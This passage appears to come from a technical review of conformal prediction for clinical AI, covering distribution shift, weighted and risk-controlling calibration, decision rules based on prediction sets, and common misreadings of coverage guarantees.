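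GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels, meaning it was right more often than its stated probabilities. On the X-ray reports, both models were overconfident. Shrestha and Kim attribute the difference to the writing, since drug labels follow a standard format, while radiologists use shorthand and hedge with phrases such as "cannot exclude". The same confidence score therefore corresponds to a different chance of being right in each kind of text, which is a form of concept shift.

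Shrestha and Kim controlled the error rate among accepted items rather than coverage. They set thresholds separately for each kind of document and never applied one kind's threshold to the other, but their figures suggest that the drug-label threshold would accept too many errors on X-ray reports. With a 5% error limit, that threshold accepted nearly all the drug-label items, because only 2.3% of them were wrong. Accepting everything GPT-4.1 extracted from the X-ray reports would give an error rate of about 20%. When they computed thresholds on the X-ray reports, none met the 5% limit for either model, so the system accepted nothing.

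This can go wrong even without a move to another hospital. In the drug-label sections on use in children, about 26% of the items were wrong, compared with 2.3% overall. A hospital that mainly looked up children's medicines would therefore see far more errors than the overall rate, by the same arithmetic as when a disease becomes more common.

Even the local thresholds let through slightly more errors than the limit allowed. With a 10% limit on the X-ray reports, 12.4% of the items accepted from GPT-4.1 were wrong, as were 13.0% of those from Llama. Shrestha and Kim chose the lowest threshold that kept calibration errors within the limit, without allowing for chance as the binomial test described earlier would have done. The items also came from only 100 reports, so they were far from independent. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer errors, but a hospital would still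 have to set the threshold on its own documents.

### Why an unusual patient can get a short list

A nonconformity score measures how badly a candidate diagnosis fits the patient according to the model, not how unusual the patient is. The one-minus-probability score depends only on the model's probabilities, which must add up to 1 across the diagnoses on its list. This holds even for a blurred photograph or a rare tumour that isn't on the list. If the model gives 0.93 to naevus, as it did for patient B, the tool returns "naevus" alone. The true diagnosis may have a very high score, but the tool cannot detect this because the true diagnosis is unknown.

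A model that performs very well on the calibration patients can make matters worse, because its threshold may be too low for a two-class tool ever to return both labels. Then the only sign of doubt is an empty set, which the software may hide. Four of the five kidney models returned no two-label sets even in Vellore, so it is no surprise that they returned none in Boston.

Prediction sets do sometimes provide a warning. Olsson and colleagues' tool, for example, flagged most of the biopsies with rare tissue types. But its threshold was extremely strict, and the model's predictions for the unusual tissue happened to be uncertain. None of those biopsies received an empty set, although the researchers interpret empty sets as a sign of unfamiliar tissue.

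A shift is easier to detect in a group of patients than in a single patient. Olsson and colleagues used a standard statistical test to compare the distribution of the model's predictions on new slides with that on the calibration slides. They needed about 49 slides to detect the new scanner, but only 10 to 12 when the laboratory had also changed. A hospital can use such a test to detect that something has changed, but not to identify which of the 49 predictions are unreliable.

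### Weighting the calibration patients

A hospital that has no labelled patients of its own may still know how its patients differ from the calibration patients. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to use this knowledge. In ordinary conformal prediction, each of the n calibration scores has a weight of 1/(n + 1). Weighted conformal prediction gives the score of patient i the weight

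pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new patient's findings. The function w is the likelihood ratio: it states how common such findings are at the new hospital relative to the calibration population. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights, added up from the smallest score, reach 1 − α. The new patient's own weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, counts as an infinitely high score.

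Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 65 and 20 are older. At the new hospital, half the patients are older, and age is the only difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones, so each older calibration patient counts four times as much as a younger one. If older patients are harder to diagnose and so have higher scores, this weighting raises the threshold.

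The weighting reduces the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb for this size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 64 in this example, so the tool's coverage will vary between calibration sets about as much as if the developers had calibrated on 64 patients instead of 100.

The guarantee of 90% coverage then holds for the new hospital, but it needs three conditions:

- The link between findings and disease must be the same in both places. Weighting cannot correct for concept shift.
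- The two populations must overlap, so that every type of patient at the new hospital could also have appeared in the calibration set. No weighting can make a calibration set of adults suitable for a children's hospital.
- The developers must know the likelihood ratio.

When the overlap is poor but not absent, some new patients have very large weights. In the example above, a patient with a weight above about 11 would account for over 10% of the total weight, and the tool would have to list every diagnosis.

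In practice, developers have to estimate the likelihood ratio. They train a second model to predict whether a patient comes from the calibration population or the new hospital. Training it requires findings from both places but no diagnoses. If the model assigns probability p to the new hospital, the patient's weight is p/(1 − p).

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with an artificial shift and a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases, the weighted version with the correct weights covered 90.8%, and the version with estimated weights covered 91.0%. The test was easy because the data had only five input variables, whereas a medical image has many thousands of pixels, and because the shift had exactly the mathematical form that one of their two estimation methods assumes.

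### Moving a model between intensive care units

Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested estimated weights on records from US intensive care units. They trained models at one hospital to predict deaths, eight types of condition, and remaining length of stay, then applied each model at other hospitals with a 90% coverage target and no new labels.

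| Prediction | Below 90%, ordinary | Below 90%, weighted | Average set, ordinary | Average set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% of evaluations | 5% | 1.31 labels | 1.64 labels |
| Type of condition | 78% | 27% | 4.85 labels | 6.81 labels |
| Remaining stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

The comparison counts every shortfall in coverage as a failure, however small, and some would occur by chance even if the patients matched the calibration data. The largest shortfalls are more informative. When ordinary conformal prediction was used to predict deaths and length of stay, its coverage fell as much as 30 percentage points below the target.

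Weighting largely restored coverage, but the sets became so large that they were often useless. With two possible labels, an average set size of 1.64 means that at least 64% of patients got both "will die" and "will survive". A range of 34 days for the remaining stay helps little when the typical stay in these units is about two days. Tuwani and Beam conclude that covariate shift explains most of the difference between the hospitals. The results only partly support this, since larger sets would have raised coverage even if the weights had been wrong.

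Their data also show little overlap between patients at different hospitals. A model that predicted which of two hospitals a patient came from had an average AUROC of 0.94. Weighting works best when this prediction is difficult. If the model were always right, no calibration patient would resemble a new one closely enough to be useful.

Two other clinical studies found no benefit from weighting. In the pancreatic cancer study, coverage was 84.7% with and without it. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, classified recordings of electrical activity in the brain and found that weighting performed about the same as the ordinary method. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating likelihood ratios from such complex data. An alternative that calibrates on the most similar recordings did better when they split recordings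 at random, but every method fell well short of the target coverage on the six-class task when the test patients were new.

However, the brain study is weak evidence. The theorem applies to the random split, so the ordinary method should have covered about 80% of recordings, its target, but it covered 53%. Distribution shift cannot explain this, so there may be an error in the software or in the description of the split.

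### Adjusting for disease frequency

If only the frequency of the diseases has changed, the weights are much simpler, because the method needs one number for each disease instead of one for each possible set of findings. Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the likelihood ratio for the findings with one for the diagnosis, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), where p(y) is the frequency of disease y in the calibration population and q(y) is its frequency at the new hospital. In the earlier example, the share of diseased patients rose from one in seven to one in two, so diseased calibration patients have a weight of 3.5 and healthy ones have a weight of 0.58.

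If a hospital knows from its own records how common each diagnosis is, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend weighting or resampling the calibration set to match. Otherwise, the developers can estimate these frequencies by running the model on unlabelled local patients. Suppose the model flags 90% of diseased and 20% of healthy patients in the original population, and 55% of all patients at the new hospital. If the first two rates also hold at the new hospital and μ is the share of its patients with the disease, then 0.9μ + 0.2(1 − μ) = 0.55, so μ is 50%. With estimated frequencies, the coverage guarantee is only approximate, but the approximation improves as the samples grow. In a test on wine-quality data, Podkopaev and Ramdas found slightly lower coverage with estimated weights than with the true ones.

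The method assumes that patients with a given disease look the same in both places. This assumption often fails when a tool moves from a specialist clinic to a screening programme, where the disease is rarer and usually at an earlier stage. Early cancers are harder to recognise, so they score higher than the cancers in the calibration set. The tool would miss more of them than the adjusted threshold allows for, and using a separate threshold for each diagnosis would have the same problem.

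### A limit on the loss of coverage

Weighting by findings or by disease frequency requires developers to know what kind of shift has occurred. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the loss that holds for any kind. For ordinary conformal prediction with independent patients, it is

loss of coverage ≤ 2(d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the population of calibration patient i and that of the new patient. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

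If every distance is 0.03, coverage can fall by at most 6 percentage points, so a tool with a 90% target still covers at least 84%. This helps explain why conformal prediction often works tolerably well on data that are not quite exchangeable. At a distance of 0.45, the permitted loss is 90 points, which leaves no guaranteed coverage. Hospitals seem to differ by more than that, because the average AUROC in Tuwani and Beam's comparison was 0.94, which requires a distance of at least 0.65.

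A tighter version of the limit compares only the nonconformity scores. The distance between these may be much smaller, because it ignores differences between patients that don't affect the model's errors. But a hospital needs its patients' true diagnoses to calculate the scores, and if it has those, it can recalibrate the tool directly.

Barber and colleagues also propose weights that developers fix in advance, for example by counting recent calibration patients more than older ones. If each patient counts 0.99 times as much as the next, a patient from 100 cases ago has a weight of 0.37. Unlike estimated likelihood ratios, fixed weights keep the full guarantee if no shift has occurred, but they reduce the effective sample size. With a factor of 0.90, the total weight of all earlier patients never reaches 9, so a tool with a 90% target would list every diagnosis for every patient.

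On Australian electricity data, this method's coverage stayed near its 90% target through a long period in which the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it. Barber and colleagues did not test it on patients. To use the method, a hospital would need a steady supply of recent cases with confirmed diagnoses.

### Recalibrating on local patients

The most reliable fix is to calculate a new threshold from the hospital's own labelled patients. This works for all three kinds of shift because it replaces the old calibration set instead of correcting it. It requires only that the local patients be exchangeable with those the tool will be used on next.

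Mehrtens and colleagues' experiment is one example. Another is *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, which recalibrated a model on 1,000 images from an outside collection and tested it on another 1,000. Coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% at targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. The theorem predicts results this close to the target after a random split. They don't show what coverage would be after the hospital changes its scanner or its mix of patients, when it would have to recalibrate again.

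Recalibrating locally takes as many patients as any other calibration, and that number is needed for each diagnosis or group with its own threshold. Mehrtens and colleagues warn that repeating this at every site could be a very large burden. If only the disease frequencies have changed, weighting takes less work, but a hospital usually needs some local diagnoses to check whether that is so.

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged, so any loss of accuracy leads to larger sets. At the 95% target, 6.4% of the outside blood-cell images received more than one label, whereas none did in the original data. With enough labelled patients in Boston, recalibration would bring the kidney models' coverage back to about 90%, but most patients would then receive both "kidney disease" and "no kidney disease".

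## Why coverage does not measure harm

Coverage counts every miss equally, so leaving out a heart attack lowers a tool's coverage no more than leaving out a strained muscle. This problem remains even when the tool has exactly 90% coverage at the hospital that uses it.

### Two chest-pain tools with the same coverage

Suppose a hospital tests two tools on the same 1,000 patients with chest pain, 60 of whom are having a heart attack. Each tool's prediction sets omit the true diagnosis for 100 patients, so both have 90% coverage. To compare harm, we can assign an invented weight of 100 to each missed heart attack and 1 to every other miss.

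| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks missed, out of 60 | 5 | 50 |
| Other diagnoses missed, out of 940 | 95 | 50 |
| Coverage, all patients | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage, patients with a heart attack | 92% | 17% |
| Total harm | 595 | 5,050 |

Tool B does more than eight times as much harm. A buyer who sees only the coverage can't tell the tools apart, and might reason that "the tool has 90% coverage, so its risk is bounded at an acceptable level". That conclusion needs four premises:

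1. At least 90% of this hospital's patients get a set that contains their true diagnosis. This can fail for the reasons already given, such as a small calibration set or a different mix of patients, but it holds for both tools here.
2. Patients come to harm only when the set omits their true diagnosis. This is false. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, point out that a set can contain the true diagnosis and the patient can still receive a harmful action. Someone whose set is "heart attack, acid reflux" counts as covered even if the doctor treats the reflux and sends them home. Long sets can also do harm by prompting unnecessary tests.
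3. Limiting the number of misses limits the harm. This is true only in a weak sense. With 100 misses among these patients, the total harm could be anything from 100, if the tool misses no heart attacks, to 6,040, if it misses all 60.
4. The limit is acceptable. A hospital has to judge this from the possible harm, and few would accept 6,040. Device-safety standards define risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, which coverage does not measure.

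Tool B therefore has the promised coverage and an unacceptable risk.

Separate thresholds for each diagnosis would rule out tool B, because a tool with a 90% threshold for heart attacks would miss only about six of the 60. Developers can also set a stricter target for dangerous conditions, such as 99% for heart attacks and 90% for everything else. The 99% threshold requires at least 99 calibration patients with heart attacks. This is the simplest way to allow for unequal harms, but it controls only omissions.

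### Putting a limit on average loss

Conformal risk control lets developers give each mistake its own weight. They choose a loss, a number for how bad a prediction set is for a patient whose true diagnosis is known. They also choose a setting λ that makes the sets larger as it increases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the expected loss for a new patient is at most α if the developers use the smallest λ for which

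n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here R̂(λ) is the empirical risk, the average loss over the n calibration patients, and B is the largest loss any one patient could have. The formula in effect adds the new patient to the calibration set with a loss of B.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. With 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the rule becomes (misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1, which allows one miss. The threshold is then the 18th smallest score, as in the first example of the skin-lesion tool.

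With the chest-pain weights, B is 100. If the hospital wants an average harm of at most 0.6 per patient and has 999 calibration patients, their total harm plus B must not exceed 600, so four missed heart attacks and 100 other misses would just pass. With fewer than 166 calibration patients, B/(n + 1) alone would exceed 0.6, and the tool would have to list every diagnosis. This minimum number of patients rises with B, the harm from the worst possible mistake.

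The weights affect only how large λ has to be. If λ is a single cut-off for all diagnoses, a heavy penalty for missing heart attacks also adds reflux and strained muscles to many lists. Developers can avoid some of these additions by designing sets that add dangerous conditions sooner, since the method works with any family of sets that never shrink as λ increases.

As Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook, this guarantee, like marginal coverage, is an average over calibration sets and new patients, so a hospital that calibrates once may have an expected loss above α. One test of the method used images of gut polyps and defined the loss as the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results roughly follow a bell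 curve, about one split in six had a loss above 11%.

An average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. An average loss of 10% could mean that the model misses a tenth of every polyp at the edge, which may hardly matter, or that it misses one polyp in ten completely.

The proof also requires that the loss never increases when a set grows. Missed diagnoses meet this condition, but unnecessary biopsies do not, because longer lists tend to cause more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the developers choose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to other losses if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding one case barely changes the result. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026)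 shows how to improve any valid rule of this kind, but the improved rule still limits only the expected loss, and only for exchangeable patients.

### Lung nodules and ECG findings

*Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to software that marks possible lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. The loss was the share of a scan's nodules that the software missed, with a limit of 10%. Four radiologists annotated the scans and often disagreed, so the researchers repeated the test with stricter and looser definitions of a true nodule. They compared conformal risk control with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, which stands in for a factory setting. The figures are averages over 10,000 random splits.

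| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Nodules found, fixed threshold | False alarms per scan, fixed threshold | Nodules found, risk control | False alarms per scan, risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 71% | 1.7 | 91% | 118.4 |
| At least two | 83% | 2.1 | 91% | 14.2 |
| At least three | 90% | 1.7 | 91% | 2.3 |
| All four | 91% | 2.0 | 91% | 2.8 |

The method met its coverage guarantee under every definition, but with 118 false alarms per scan, its output is useless to a radiologist. For nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, the fixed threshold already found 90%, so the method mainly added a formal guarantee.

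Hulsman and colleagues average over scans rather than nodules. If the software finds nine of ten nodules in one patient's scan and one of two in another's, it has found 83% of all nodules, but the average per scan is 70%. Averaging over nodules would give less weight to the patient with two nodules. The loss still counts a missed cancer the same as a missed harmless nodule, and Hulsman and colleagues acknowledge that patients might want assurances about malignancy.

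*Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues) shows the problem more clearly. It used a model that recognises 23 types of finding on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The loss was the share of an ECG's true findings missing from the list of predicted findings. With a limit of 10% on the average loss, the average loss on new ECGs was 10.0% and the average list had 2.92 entries. With a limit of 5%, the average loss was 5.4% and the average list had 4.13 entries.

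One of the 23 findings is "normal", which applies to 44% of the test ECGs. Omitting it for a healthy person gives the maximum loss of 1, while omitting only the heart attack for a patient with signs of both a heart attack and a conduction block gives a loss of 0.5. Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern, a sign of an extra electrical pathway that can cause dangerous heart rhythms, appeared in only eight of about 2,200 test ECGs. Missing every case would raise the average loss by less than 0.4 percentage points. Pham and colleagues recognise that missed findings differ in their clinical consequences and leave separate limits for future work.

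Weighting errors by potential harm can make a tool much less useful. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images and may decline to answer. It sorted the questions into three levels of potential harm, weighted 1, 3 and 9. On one dataset, with a 20% limit on the weighted error rate, weighting roughly halved the share of the workload that the models could answer, even with the best possible threshold. On another dataset the share rose slightly, so developers can't assume that weighting will reduce it.

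### Choosing an action from a prediction set

A doctor who receives a set still has to decide what to do. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, studied this as a choice between actions whose value depends on the true diagnosis. In their medical example, the diagnosis comes from a chest X-ray and the values are as follows, with 10 the best:

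| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Under the max-min rule, the doctor finds each action's worst value among the diagnoses in the set, then takes the action whose worst value is highest. If the set is pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst values are 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for more tests, so the doctor orders more tests.

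The max-min rule is optimal for a risk-averse person who wants the highest value they can count on with probability 1 − α, which finance calls the value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if such a person knows only the set and its marginal coverage, no other rule does better against the least favourable population. They also prove that applying the rule to a suitable set can achieve the best result this person could get by knowing the full probability distribution. But such a set has to be designed around the values in the table, which ordinary conformal prediction ignores.

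A test on a public collection of chest X-rays compared risk-averse calibration, a method that builds these sets, with a rule that always took the action with the highest expected value under a model's adjusted probabilities. That rule chose "no action" for over 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. Risk-averse calibration with α = 0.02 reduced this to under 10%, while the average value across all patients fell by less than 5%.

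This is a large safety gain for a small loss, but the model was evidently poor at recognising COVID-19. With the values in the table, taking no action has the highest expected value only if the probability of "normal" is above about 54%. The model must therefore have judged most of the COVID-19 images more likely normal than not. An AI system also helped produce the values, so the 5% does not measure clinical loss.

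Most decision theory assumes a risk-neutral person, who wants the best result on average. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that no single best procedure exists for such a person, because a set doesn't show how credible each of its members is. They describe several plausible ways to fill the gap, and these can lead to different treatments. Take the set "normal, pneumonia" and the table above:

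- A doctor who treats both diagnoses as equally likely gets an expected value of 6 from antibiotics, 5.5 from more tests and 5 from no action, and so prescribes antibiotics.
- A doctor in a clinic where normal X-rays are nine times as common as pneumonia may use that ratio. No action then has an expected value of 9, far above the others.
- A doctor who follows the max-min rule orders more tests.

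All three have the same set and the same coverage guarantee. Hullman and colleagues accept that risk aversion may be reasonable in diagnosis and treatment, but whether it is reasonable depends on the decision.

### Dangerous diagnoses outside the set

The max-min rule ignores every diagnosis outside the set. If the set contains only "normal", the rule leads to no action, however severe the consequences would be if the set were wrong. Value at risk has the same flaw, because it does not limit how bad outcomes can be in the worst fraction α of cases.

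Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore look for the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. If the set has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing the truth, the worst expected loss of an action is

L(in) + α · max(L(out) − L(in), 0),

where L(in) is the action's largest loss for any diagnosis in the set and L(out) is its largest loss for any diagnosis outside it. They convert the values in the table to losses by subtracting each from 10. For the set "normal" and α = 0.1, no action has a worst expected loss of 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and more tests have one of 6. No action is better.

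They then multiply the losses from severe mistakes by ten, so that taking no action has a loss of 100 if the patient has pneumonia or COVID-19. The worst expected loss from taking no action rises to 10, while that from ordering more tests stays at 6. The doctor should therefore order tests, even though the tool returned only "normal". With these losses, taking no action is the better choice only if α is below 6%.

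In experiments on the same X-ray collection, the two methods performed similarly with the original losses, although Wang and Dobriban's made fewer of the worst mistakes. With the tenfold losses, the average loss rose sharply under risk-averse calibration as α increased. It stayed stable under Wang and Dobriban's method, which made almost none of the worst mistakes.

The formula assumes that 1 − α coverage holds for each individual patient, which no useful method can guarantee for every population. Wang and Dobriban still use the formula with marginal coverage and rely on experiments to show that it helps. The assumption can be badly wrong for one-label sets. A doctor who used α = 0.1 in the formula for the earlier biopsy tool would be too confident in its one-label sets, 25% of which were incorrect.

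Predicting an outcome such as survival raises a further difficulty, because the doctor's choice of treatment changes the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) replaces ordinary coverage with coverage of the outcome that results from the action a decision-maker chooses with the help of the prediction set.

Li and Yu limit harmful actions directly. Developers first specify which conditions are severe and which actions would be harmful for them, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. The requirement is then

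P(harmful action | severe condition) ≤ δ.

The probability covers only severe cases, so a large number of healthy patients cannot dilute it. The method penalises harmful actions when it builds the sets, then tests on separate patients whether the requirement holds with high confidence. On COVID-19 X-rays, where all three abnormal conditions counted as severe and doing nothing counted as harmful, its error rate was 0.54%, compared with 4.68% for Wang and Dobriban's method. The average loss over all patients rose from 0.391 to 1.181, because avoiding those errors meant accepting actions with higher losses in other cases. Always taking the safe action would have given an average loss of 2.935.

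Proving a low rate of harm takes many severe cases. In one split of the X-ray data, the error rate on the test images was 0.50%, but the 366 severe calibration cases were only enough to show that it was below 4.69%. In a test on skin images, none of the 42 patients with squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, received a harmful action. The upper limit was still 21.6%, partly because Li and Yu tested many policies and groups at once and had to allow for lucky results. Even with a single test at 95% confidence, zero errors in 42 cases would leave a rate of up to 6.9% possible. Their software therefore does not certify a 5% limit for this cancer, which is more useful to a hospital than an overall guarantee that hides the lack of evidence for it.

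### Weighing harms with a probability

A risk-neutral doctor with a calibrated probability can weigh expected harms directly. Suppose that missing a heart attack has a harm of 100, as before, and that a blood test that would detect it has a burden of 2. Testing is worthwhile if 100 times the probability of a heart attack is more than 2, which means the probability must be above 2%.

A prediction set can discard the probabilities needed to calculate expected harm. If the tool includes only diagnoses with a probability of at least 20%, it omits heart attack both for a patient with a 1% probability of having one and for a patient with a 19% probability. The expected harm of skipping the test is 19 times as high for the second patient, but the two patients' sets may be identical.

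If a tool reports probabilities, users can also weigh mistakes differently without changing it. In the X-ray example, suppose the only possibilities are "normal" and COVID-19. With the original losses, taking no action is better than ordering more tests if the probability of "normal" is above 57%. If the losses for severe mistakes are ten times as large, the threshold rises to 94%. If leaving 60% of COVID-19 patients without any action seems unacceptable, that result is at least partly due to the values in the table, which make an unnecessary test for a healthy person more than half as bad as ignoring COVID-19. In both of Wang and Dobriban's X-ray experiments, acting on adjusted probabilities gave the lowest average loss.

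This works only if the probabilities are trustworthy, and the raw outputs of neural networks often are not. Full calibration covers the probabilities of all the diagnoses jointly. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) states that the amount of data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Full calibration is realistic for a question such as "heart attack or not", but hardly for a list of 40 skin diseases.

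They show that a weaker property called decision calibration can be enough. It requires the probabilities to be right on average among the patients for whom they would lead to the same action. A doctor who knows only that the probabilities have this property gets the best worst-case expected result by acting as if they were correct. The developers must know in advance which actions are possible and how much harm each could do, although one set of probabilities can serve several users who weigh those harms differently.

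Doctors often know something that the model does not, such as how the patient looks or when the pain began. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability calibrated on the model's inputs may then be wrong for the doctor's purposes, and that following it can lead to a worse decision than relying on the additional information. A prediction set has the same problem, because the tool builds it from the same inputs. But a doctor who sees a 19% probability of a heart attack can adjust that number, whereas a prediction set that omits heart attack doesn't show how close the diagnosis came to being included.

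## How clinicians and researchers interpret and use uncertainty outputs

Even when a tool's guarantee holds at the hospital that uses it, a doctor can misunderstand what it promises. A doctor who looks coverage up in the medical literature may well find it described wrongly. Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), listed four misreadings she had noticed in papers on medical uses of the method:

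1. Conformal prediction measures the uncertainty for an individual patient.
2. The nonconformity score shows how unusual a patient is, which protects the tool against distribution shift.
3. Newer versions keep their coverage under distribution shift without any further assumptions.
4. Conformal prediction can only ever guarantee marginal coverage.

The first three mistakes overstate what a coverage guarantee provides, and the fourth understates it. The list comes from Hullman's own reading, so it doesn't show how common each mistake is, but the first three are easy to find.

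### The promise of personalised uncertainty

Hullman's example of the first mistake is a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues. They argue that developers usually optimise AI tools for accuracy across a population, so the tools cannot give a reliable answer to a patient who asks "Are you sure?". They present conformal prediction as a way to get "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". Hullman does not dispute that aim, but she argues that conformal prediction does not achieve it.

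The mistake undermines the commentary's argument, because coverage is also a population average. A tool with 95% coverage has the same weakness that Banerji and colleagues find in a tool with 95% accuracy. For "personalised measures of uncertainty", they cite, among others, Vovk's 2012 paper, in which he proves that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual.

The list of diagnoses does differ from patient to patient, and they attach "some general assumptions" to the guarantee, but they don't name those assumptions. Even under exchangeability, the guarantee would hold only on average across patients, not for each individual.

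Another passage in the commentary could do more harm in a clinic. Banerji and colleagues write that the list will be long if the model is unsure or overconfident, and short if its confidence rests on reliable clinical evidence. Calibration lengthens the lists when a model is overconfident on average, because it raises the threshold for everyone, but it cannot identify which patients the model is overconfident about. Patient B in the skin-lesion example got the single label "naevus" because the model gave it 0.93, and the list would be the same if that 0.93 came from an irrelevant mark on the photograph. A doctor who believed the commentary would trust one-label lists most, although the theorem does not guarantee their accuracy.

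Specialists also mistake the coverage level for the probability that an individual patient's prediction set is correct. Anthony Bellotti completed a PhD using conformal prediction in 2006. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) describe a patient whose prediction set at the 95% level contains diseases B and D, and write that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". Later in the paper they correctly explain that coverage is marginal, using an imaginary tool that is set to 90% but covers 94% of men and 85% of women. With that tool, 90% would be the wrong figure for a female patient even if the doctor knew only her sex.

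A reader commenting on Hullman's article suggested a more modest interpretation: when a set does not give a single answer, the tool cannot classify that patient at the confidence level the user requested. Hullman accepted that wording, provided nobody takes it to mean that we know the probability of either answer for that patient.

### Unusual patients and new hospitals

Bellotti and Zhao also come close to the second misreading. They expect an unusual patient to get a large prediction set, which would warn the user. The usual scores don't ensure this, as the section on distribution shift explained. But they add that developers can design a score specifically to find unusual inputs, and cite one that compares each new case with its nearest neighbours and was tested on ship routes. Their suggestion is sound for a score of that kind, but it doesn't apply to the one-minus-probability score that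 many medical papers use.

On the third misreading, Hullman points out that even the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which she thinks makes the fewest assumptions, requires developers to choose which kinds of shift to protect against.

The fatty-liver paper quoted earlier claims that exchangeability "permits certain forms of distributional shift" and cites Barber and colleagues, whose paper is about what happens when exchangeability fails. The fatty-liver paper's limitations section correctly says the opposite, that differences between centres in laboratory calibration or patient demographics violate exchangeability. It treats these violations as mild because coverage was 91.3% among 850 people, against a target of 90%. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since 438 of the 850 came from the same two centres as the calibration patients and only 412 came from a third centre.

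The paper also partly credits conformal calibration for the model's stable performance at the third centre, where its AUROC fell by only 0.021. This explanation is almost certainly wrong, because AUROC depends on how the model ranks patients by risk, and setting a conformal threshold doesn't change the ranking. XGBoost, a competing model in the same comparison, had a similar drop of 0.022.

The paper makes another mistake that is not on Hullman's list. The study repeated the calibration 1,000 times with 437 people each, and coverage never fell below 90%. The paper presents this as agreement with the theorem's lower bound, but that bound applies to the average coverage across calibrations, not to each one. With 437 independent patients, nearly half of all calibrations should fall slightly short of 90%. Even if average coverage is 91.3%, as the study measured, more than 100 of the 1,000 should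 fall short. The absence of any shortfalls is therefore a reason to look for something odd in the test, such as many tied scores.

The paper is less misleading when it describes a one-label set as a sign that the model is confident in that label "at level 1 − α", or 90%. The average set had 1.12 labels, so if no sets were empty, about 12% of people got both labels and 88% got one. All the misses, 8.7% of people, were then among the one-label answers, which gives those answers an error rate of 9.9%. The 90% reading is nearly right here because the tool rarely returned both labels. It would have been badly wrong for the biopsy tool described earlier, which returned both labels for 60% of patients.

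The study adds 0.05 to a person's risk score if their prediction set contains both labels, then sorts people into low, moderate and high risk with cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.60. According to the paper, this sends ambiguous patients for further tests instead of falsely reassuring them, but the adjustment changes the group only for people who were already within 0.05 of the next cut-off. For example, someone with a score of 0.50 whose set contains both labels moves up to 0.55 and stays in the moderate group.

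### A "practical safeguard" with 94.2% coverage

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* describes conformal prediction as "a practical safeguard for clinical deployment". On images from the original collection, measured coverage was 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7%, slightly below the targets of 95%, 90% and 80%.

These shortfalls should not be given much weight. With 1,282 calibration images and 3,205 test images, chance would produce a gap of 0.8 percentage points or more about one time in eight, even if all the images were independent. The images were not independent, because the calibration images came from about six patients and the test images from 16, so a considerably larger gap would not be surprising. The abstract properly reports the shortfalls and does not claim that the targets were met.

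The word "safeguard" is a problem because a safeguard is supposed to catch the model's errors, and coverage doesn't measure how many it caught. With the score this paper uses, every non-empty set contains the model's first choice. That choice was right for roughly 99% of the images, yet at the 95% target the sets contained the true label for only 94.2%. About 5% of the images must therefore have had empty sets even though the model's first choice was correct. At the 80% target, the same must be true of about a fifth of the images.

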